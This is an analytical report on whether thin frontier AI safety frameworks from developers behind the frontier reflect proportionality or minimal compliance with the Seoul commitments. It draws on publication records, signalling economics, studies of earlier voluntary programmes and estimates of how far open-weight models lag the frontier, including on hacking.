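# Whether lighter AI safety frameworks are proportionate or minimal compliance

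## What safety frameworks promise and two explanations for thin ones

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its AI models. Severe risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or automating an attack on critical infrastructure. Wrong answers and offensive text mostly fall under other policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

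Some safety frameworks state which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release and how the company would detect them, while others describe only general good practice. Several of the thin ones come from followers, meaning developers whose best model is measurably behind the frontier (the capability level of the most advanced general-purpose models at a given date). These frameworks may be appropriately thin, since weaker models need fewer safeguards, or the companies may have written the least that would satisfy a summit pledge, their customers and their regulators. It can be hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

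### How the parts of a framework connect

Suppose a company worries about biological weapons. It starts with a threat model, which is a plausible route from its AI model to a catastrophe. Its biologists reason that a graduate with bad intentions can already find a lot of published material but would probably fail in the laboratory, where experiments go wrong for reasons that textbooks leave out. An AI model that could reliably diagnose those failures would remove that obstacle.

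The company then fixes a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. In this invented example, the model reaches the threshold if biology graduates using it complete a set laboratory task at twice the rate of graduates who have only a search engine. Real thresholds are rarely this precise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR excerpts, set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Each company judges for itself how much help is significant or meaningful.

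The company then evaluates the model. A laboratory trial with human participants is slow and expensive, so the company begins with a cheap substitute, a written test of troubleshooting questions. Only a model that scores above an agreed mark goes on to the trial, in which participants work with a harmless organism. The results are meaningful only if the testers put real effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out everything the model can do. A model that refuses a question scores as badly as one that does not know the answer, but someone who gets around the refusal can use the model's full ability.

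If the model crosses the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it named beforehand. These might include filters on biology questions, identity checks on users, and security strong enough to stop a thief from copying the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would let the thief run the model without any filter). If the safeguards are not ready or do not work, the company must withhold the model from release and, under the stricter frameworks, stop developing it.

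Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this structure an if-then commitment, in which the developer takes a given action if a model reaches a given capability. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes frameworks as setting thresholds, evaluations and mitigations before developers build the model. This order matters because a company that has already paid for a model and announced its launch has strong reasons to decide that the capability is less dangerous than it had thought.

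The parts of a framework depend on one another, so omitting even a short one can do a lot of damage. If a framework lists safeguards without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell when the company has committed to apply them. A model can also easily appear to stay below a threshold if the company does not make a serious effort to elicit its capabilities. In METR's tally, all twelve frameworks contain some deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine contain capability thresholds, eight contain conditions for halting development, and only seven express an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The tally records only whether a framework has a passage on each subject, so it probably makes the weaker frameworks look stronger than they are.

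A follower avoids much of the expense if its model fails the troubleshooting questions, which are cheap to run, because the company's own rule then requires no trial or special safeguards. The company can instead make an inability claim, which says the model is safe, whatever its safeguards, because it lacks the dangerous capability. That argument can be sound, but only if the test is good and someone has run it properly.

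### What the companies promised in Seoul

Many of these frameworks stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but also Cohere, G42, Naver, Mistral AI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later, judging by the signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

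*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the most important commitments. Paragraph I commits signatories to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Paragraph II commits them to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose those thresholds, and monitor how close their models are to a breach. Paragraph III covers the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights. Paragraph IV covers what a company will do when a model reaches a threshold, and includes the document's strongest promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases.

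The remaining paragraphs cover continued investment, internal roles and resources, public transparency, and the role of outsiders. They give companies discretion. A company may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still share more detail with its home government, "as appropriate". It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

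The commitments end by defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Every reference to models in the commitments applies only to frontier models. A follower's models, by definition, do not match the most advanced ones, so it can argue that the duties to assess, set thresholds, mitigate and halt do not yet apply to anything it has built. The duty to publish a framework still applies, because it falls on the organisation. On this reading, the pledge requires a follower to write a document about models it does not have, so a short document would be unsurprising.

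The argument has two weaknesses. First, the text gives no date for "the most advanced models". If the phrase means the best models of May 2024, the pledge covers a follower as soon as it catches up with them, even if the leaders have since moved on. If it means the best models at any given time, a company that always stays a year behind is never covered, even if its models eventually become far more capable than any that existed when it signed. That reading fits poorly with the purpose of the commitments, because whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on its capabilities, not directly on its rank among rivals. Second, the UK government presented the sixteen signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world, and a company that accepts the credit for a frontier pledge would struggle to claim later in good faith that it has no frontier models.

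### The case for proportionality

The best argument for light frameworks comes from the heavy ones. An if-then commitment is proportionate by design: below the threshold, the developer does not owe the extra safeguards. A follower that skips the expensive steps while its models remain weak is applying the same logic as Anthropic or OpenAI, only from further down the scale. There is precedent for this among safety specialists too. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example draft for developers whose models are not yet at the forefront, and it starts them on preliminary, low-cost evaluations, with a separate set of "frontier measures" for later. (METR offers it as an illustration and does not recommend it as policy.)

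Cost makes the argument stronger. Laboratory trials, expert testers and security against well-resourced thieves cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty million users or fifty corporate clients. If the follower's model cannot cause severe harm, spending that money adds almost no safety and leaves less for problems the model does have. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, took this position in the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, saying companies should consider all possible risks but concentrate on those most likely to cause problems.

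Uniform duties would also favour large companies, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter post of October 2026, makes this charge against the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of internal controls and outside audits that six large companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. According to the post, the signatories already operate these controls, while mid-tier and open-weight developers (those who let anyone download their models) would have to build them from nothing if the pledge became law. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has similarly described the leading companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors. The point about fixed costs could hold even if the leading companies have other motives.

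The premise that weaker models cannot do severe harm may hold for a given model, but not simply because that model is behind the frontier. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company whose model later reaches that level faces the same uncertainty, even if the leading models are by then well ahead.

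### The case for minimal compliance

A company that does not care about severe risks still has reasons to publish a framework. Doing so keeps it in good standing with the governments that announced the pledge, gives its sales team something to show cautious customers, and may make calls for regulation less urgent. If the framework commits the company only to what it already planned to do, the only work required is a few weeks of drafting. Anyone is also unlikely to check whether the company complies. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of developers' compliance with their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. A company that cares only about its own interests would therefore write something short and vague and call it proportionate.

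The record of earlier promises gives this suspicion some support. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Minimal compliance is therefore not limited to companies that follow the industry's leaders. In December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, METR still listed six signatories without any framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

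Mistral, Cohere and eight other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge was too weak. Mistral's signature is at least awkward, given that it missed the Seoul deadline. Still, a missed deadline is weak evidence about motive, since a small company with modest models might reasonably have put the paperwork last, as proportionality would lead one to expect.

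### Four tests

Both explanations predict that a follower will publish a thin framework, so a thin framework is not evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ on four other things.

If frameworks are proportionate, companies with stronger models should have stronger frameworks, and companies with similar models should have similar ones. If companies write the minimum, framework strength should depend on outside pressure from regulators, customers and journalists. The companies with the best models also tend to have the most money and attract the most scrutiny, so a loose correlation between capability and framework strength would fit either explanation. Mismatches are more informative, because proportionality can't explain a frontier developer with a thin framework, and minimal compliance can't easily explain a developer with weak models that writes a full framework without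 outside pressure. Outside grading, such as the criterion-by-criterion scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides data for this comparison.

A company that sincerely believes its models are too weak to need safeguards should be able to name a measurable condition that would show this had changed. It can then make a deferred commitment, a promise to write or apply fuller safeguards once a stated condition is met, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. With a statement like "We will revisit this policy as our models advance", no event ever obliges the company to act. Under a note to the Seoul text, thresholds should be ones whose breach can be assessed. A measurable threshold does not guarantee sincerity, because a company can set it comfortably out of reach, choose a benchmark that soon loses its meaning, or measure the score in private.

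One test is whether a company's safety duties grew as its models became more capable. Comparing a company with its own past removes some of the differences in size and culture that complicate comparisons between companies. If a light framework is proportionate, better models will bring more testing and tighter safeguards, either because the company revises the framework or because a model crosses a threshold already in it. If the framework is minimal compliance, it will stay unchanged through several generations of models, with revisions clustered around summits and new laws. The test concerns the models' own capability, so a company that has doubled its models' abilities has less justification for a light framework even if it remains just as far behind the leaders.

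One test of a framework is whether it contains anything that a firm would avoid if it didn't mean it. Economists call such an act a costly signal: it shows commitment because an uncommitted firm would lose more than it gained by doing it. Paying an outside evaluator and publishing the findings, whatever they are, would qualify. How much a promise to halt demands of a company depends on how likely the company is to reach the threshold. A developer far below it gives up almost nothing on the day of signing, even though the promise looks like the most demanding item in any framework. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary on the White House accord, notes that public commitments could let the FTC punish companies that fail to keep them. If so, a precise promise exposes a company to more risk than a vague one. The presence of a costly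 signal is better evidence of sincerity than its absence is of insincerity, because a sincere company may lack the money for one.

Both explanations can be true of the same company, because proportionality is mainly about whether the safeguards match the risk, while minimal compliance is about why the company wrote what it did. A developer might have harmless models and also have written the bare minimum, so that its framework is adequate today by luck. The motive starts to matter when the models improve, because a company that wrote its framework only to meet a deadline has no reason of its own to add to it.

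## The frameworks published for the Paris summit deadline

The deadline for the Seoul pledge was 10 February 2025, when the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Only five companies had a framework at the start of that year. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the pledge was made. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published theirs in the middle of 2024.

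Five more companies published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025: Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. The name of Amazon's file, which METR linked to the following month, ends in "final-2-9", apparently for 9 February, the day before the summit. xAI published a draft in February. An early-2025 copy of METR's list still includes NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, but NVIDIA had published one by March. Google DeepMind already had a framework and published a new version in the same week as Meta's first.

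| Signatory | First framework | Revised by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes |
| Magic, Naver | Mid-2024 | No |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | Early February 2025 | No |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | No |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | n/a |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | n/a |

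*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) stated that November that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least twelve. That is correct, but the growth was not steady. Seven companies published frameworks around the deadline, and no others did for the next nine months. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

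### The companies that published nothing

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the pledge. The eight are the six companies with no document, plus IBM and Samsung, which had published only related documents.

01.AI and MiniMax are the oddest cases. The UK government added them to its public list as late signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, and ten months later they had still not kept their promise. The approach of another summit made no visible difference. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says the next summit will be in India in February 2026. Two months before that date, the same six companies had published nothing.

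A company could also publish a document without fulfilling the whole pledge. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. According to its press release (The Midas Project, 2025), ten had not fulfilled every component of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. ITU summarises the group's tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short.

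METR's count differs from the watchdog's because they differ on whether a document with large exceptions counts as a commitment. Meta's framework promises certain security measures only to the extent that they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A company could comply with either provision and do very little. However, the grades are one small group's opinion of the texts, and a stricter or more lenient grader could easily have given different ones.

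The companies that published no framework apparently faced few consequences. The Seoul text sets no penalty, so the visible consequences are bad publicity and bad grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades only to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. But xAI had published a framework, DeepSeek never signed the pledge, and the index grades companies in six domains, so it is hard to attribute Mistral's failing grade to non-publication in particular.

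The consequences were probably even smaller for the three Chinese signatories. Chinese rules already require companies to register public-facing generative models and pass a security assessment before release, and Zhang and colleagues describe those rules as mainly about content and security, and less about catastrophic risk. The regulator that can block Zhipu's product has not made a Seoul-style framework a condition of release, and an F from a San Francisco nonprofit is unlikely to have lost the company any sales.

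### What a cheap document tells an outsider

Michael Spence set out the economics of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If able people find the degree easier to earn, employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would have one and employers would learn nothing from it.

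The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all AI companies are committed to safety, but customers can't tell which ones. A company wins $10 million of extra business if customers know it is committed, $5 million if they think there is an even chance that it is, and nothing if they know it is not. A thin framework takes a few weeks to draft and costs any company $0.2 million.

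If customers avoid companies without a framework, both kinds of company publish one. Each gains $5 million and spends $0.2 million on the document, so each is $4.8 million better off. Since every company now has a framework, publishing one doesn't help customers tell which half of the companies are committed.

Suppose companies can also submit to a binding audit. An outside evaluator tests the models, checks the safeguards and publishes the results, and the company must withhold any model that fails. A committed company already does most of this work, so the audit costs it $3 million. An uncommitted company would have to build the safeguards from nothing and accept product delays, which would cost it $14 million. Even with the full $10 million reward, it would lose $4 million, so it declines. The committed company accepts and gains $7 million. Customers can therefore infer that an audited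 company is committed.

The audit separates committed companies from uncommitted ones because the reward exceeds the cost only for the committed. This can fail for small companies. A sincere follower with a fifth of the customers might gain only $2 million from being believed, while the audit would cost it $3 million. It would stay out and look like a company with something to hide. If a government paid $2 million of every company's audit bill, the small sincere company would join, but the large uncommitted one would still stay out because its $12 million cost would exceed the $10 million reward.

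By February 2025 a framework was easier to write than it had been for the first companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published examples, and in August 2024 METR had described what those examples had in common, so a newcomer could take its headings from there. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many better passages were therefore already available to adapt. Carrying out what a passage promises may take more work than copying it, and that is a more likely reason for leaving it out than the difficulty of writing it.

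Outsiders can't tell much about whether a company's models are dangerous from its decision not to publish a safety framework. If a thin framework takes almost no effort to write, a company that doesn't write one must either expect to gain almost nothing from it or worry that someone will hold it to the text. A company with reckless plans would still publish one if it expected that to help sales.

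### Evidence from earlier voluntary programmes

Economists have studied the same problem in industries where they can measure the results. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association started in the years after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. Members promised to follow environmental and safety codes, but the programme had no effective way to punish those that didn't. King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions that members' and non-members' plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business.

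Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, so a customer who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have been wrong on average.

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied 133 American electric utilities and the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to limit carbon dioxide emissions that the Department of Energy ran from 1995 to 2000. As a group, participants reduced emissions no more than non-participants. Early joiners did reduce their emissions, but late joiners mostly got credit for taking part without doing the same. The early joiners had also been under more political pressure, so conscience alone doesn't explain why they joined early.

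By analogy, one would expect more from the five companies that had frameworks before 2025 than from the seven that published around the deadline. The analogy is loose, because a utility's carbon dioxide emissions can be measured, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much an AI company has reduced catastrophic risk. Researchers mostly have to score what the companies publish.

The closest study of that kind concerns an earlier pledge. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and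 agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. (Apple signed alone in July 2024.) Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

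The date of signing may not explain the difference in scores, although the pattern resembles the Climate Challenge. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and they had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group. Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, since Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Still, its low score suggests that resources and business model may explain much of the difference between the July and September groups.

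The wording of the commitments makes it hard to argue that the September signatories owed less because their models were weaker. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could have argued that it had none. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model, which would normally include its next flagship, however far behind the leaders it was. A better defence of proportionality is that some commitments made little sense for some signatories. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that the pledge asked companies that largely don't develop models to strengthen their protection of model weights.

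Scores on individual commitments tend to fall as the cost rises. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also advertising. All sixteen also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. For the security of model weights, which is expensive, the average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros, no full marks and three indicators the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

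This is roughly what minimal compliance predicts, with one important reservation. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company may have a good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But every indicator of weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. <br>

### What companies gain from a published framework

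Signing a summit pledge gives a company a place beside heads of government and demands little in return, and the Paris summit did little to change that. *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes leaders who preferred to talk about action and faster progress, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the event a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in the Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements. On the day of the deadline, Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported that speakers at the summit said voluntary pledges on risk reporting had brought patchy results. Companies that had published nothing therefore faced some complaints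 but very little pressure from the summit's main participants.

Sales are a steadier incentive. A bank that wants to buy an AI system will usually ask the supplier how it manages risk, and a published policy is a convenient answer. Cohere openly wrote its framework for such customers, describing it as a guide to how the company helps enterprises build secure products. Banks have no particular reason to ask about pathogens, so a framework written for them will naturally concentrate on the problems they do have.

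*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A company that competes for researchers who worry about catastrophic risk has more reason to write a serious framework than one whose recruits rarely ask about the subject, even if their models are equally capable.

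Companies may also have hoped to make regulation look unnecessary. If so, they only partly succeeded. Yoshua Bengio told Computer Weekly at the time of the Seoul summit that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledge, and Zhang and colleagues report that the frameworks have since informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. A company that expects lawmakers to copy existing practice has a reason to keep that practice modest, and to avoid precise promises if it thinks a regulator may one day enforce them.

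None of these benefits depends much on how good the framework is. A government announcing a list of signatories, or a buyer filling in a supplier questionnaire, mostly needs to know that the document exists. Specialist watchdogs and researchers choosing an employer are more likely to read it, but many followers can ignore both groups.

### Whether a late first version is a bad sign

The rush before the Paris summit shows that the pledge caused companies to publish their frameworks, but it is poor evidence about their motives. Sincere companies also publish close to deadlines, because lawyers have to approve a public commitment and engineers have to agree that they can meet it, and both jobs tend to stay unfinished until there is a date. Some of the companies that published in February 2025 may have spent months on their frameworks.

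A thin first version can also be a reasonable start. Under the Seoul text, as archived by AGORA, companies' approaches are expected to evolve, and companies should explain the changes publicly. Meta calls its framework a first iteration, and Cohere describes its own as the first published version. If the companies did intend to develop these frameworks further, revisions should have followed.

Seven companies first published frameworks in 2025, and by December METR's list showed a later update only for xAI. Ten months is not long, however. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year, and G42 promised an annual external review, so neither was overdue. Microsoft promised a discussion every six months, which need not change the text. Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA said they would update their documents but named no date, so outsiders cannot tell when an update is late.

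METR's tally of what each framework contains changed slightly between March and December, but this is weak evidence that the frameworks improved. In December, METR credited Meta with a timetable for evaluations that it had not credited in March. But it still quoted Meta's description of the document as a first iteration, so METR may have read the same text more generously.

Revisions can also weaken a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some new versions made commitments less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. Although Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it cited collective action problems.

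Naver has had longer than the February group to build on its first version. The company says in its framework that it will update the document continuously to keep up with changing environments, but more than a year after publication, METR's list showed no update.

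## How far follower developers trail the frontier

The argument for a light framework holds only while a company's models are weak, and models usually improve. How long a follower has to write fuller rules depends largely on its capability lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and the follower's own model reaching it. A follower three years behind can wait until frontier models reach a dangerous ability and still have time to write those rules, but one three months behind more or less has to write them in advance.

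Open-weight models are the best for measuring how far follower developers trail the frontier, because outsiders can download and test them without asking the developer. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). Z.ai is the most relevant here because it signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and still had not published a safety framework by December 2025.

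### Turning a score into a date

Researchers measure a lag by scoring the follower's model on a test and looking up when the frontier passed that score. The test may be a single suite of tasks, such as hacking exercises, or an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before Moonshot reached it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 159.4, almost 8 points higher than Moonshot's model.

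These scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, wide enough to include the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. To account for this uncertainty, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeatedly drew benchmark results at random from the full set and recalculated the models' scores. They counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the repeats. They made this comparison for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model then available, and found an average lag of four months.

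The 5% rule is lenient, because an open-weight model could score below the older model in 94% of the repeats and still count as having caught up. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

Six months also fits the gap in points better than four. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, four months of progress is about 5 points. But Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months. Their four-month figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

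An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The point figures in the two estimates are not comparable, because Epoch has apparently refitted the scale in between. In 2025 it likened 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its later table those models are less than 3 points apart. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, since the later figure covers only five months.

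Other tests put the lag at three to eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares the release dates of models with similar scores on an Artificial Analysis index. It finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was level with a GPT-5.4 model that was 3.4 months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), where the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

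CAISI's method uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A 400-point lead on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91%. In May, CAISI (2026) used its own set of tests to put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind.

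### The lag on hacking

A general index mixes dangerous abilities with harmless ones such as school mathematics, so the lag on a particular dangerous ability is more useful for a safety framework. Of the dangerous abilities, outsiders have measured hacking best, because they can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. A realistic test of help with biological weapons needs a laboratory and human participants.

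AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a suite of 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles that a technically trained person without security experience could solve to problems that usually require ten years' experience. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

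The other kind of test was a longer attack. In "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this exercise was therefore longer than the headline range suggests. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer of them and partly because a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for a step or may have lost track of a long plan.

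AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 supports this warning. It found the model about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, and neither figure can be assumed to apply to biology. AISI also says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

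*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. In "The Last Ones", a test that involves a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes call these results preliminary and do not estimate the lag in months.

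Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without human help. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a full working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome flaws, and Mythos Preview in 56. That would mean a follower had matched much of April's jump by August.

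Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs an independent check. Barry provides one for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of only hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index but was still 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. The two findings are compatible, because a model can catch up on one kind of attack before it catches up on hacking overall.

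| Estimate | Model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's full set | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's full set | About 6 |
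| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |

### How long a follower has to prepare

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and the more serious Critical. Adding a follower's lag to the dates when OpenAI's models reached these thresholds gives an estimate of when the follower's models will reach them. OpenAI first treated a model as High, as a precaution, in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card of 5 February 2026. It named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

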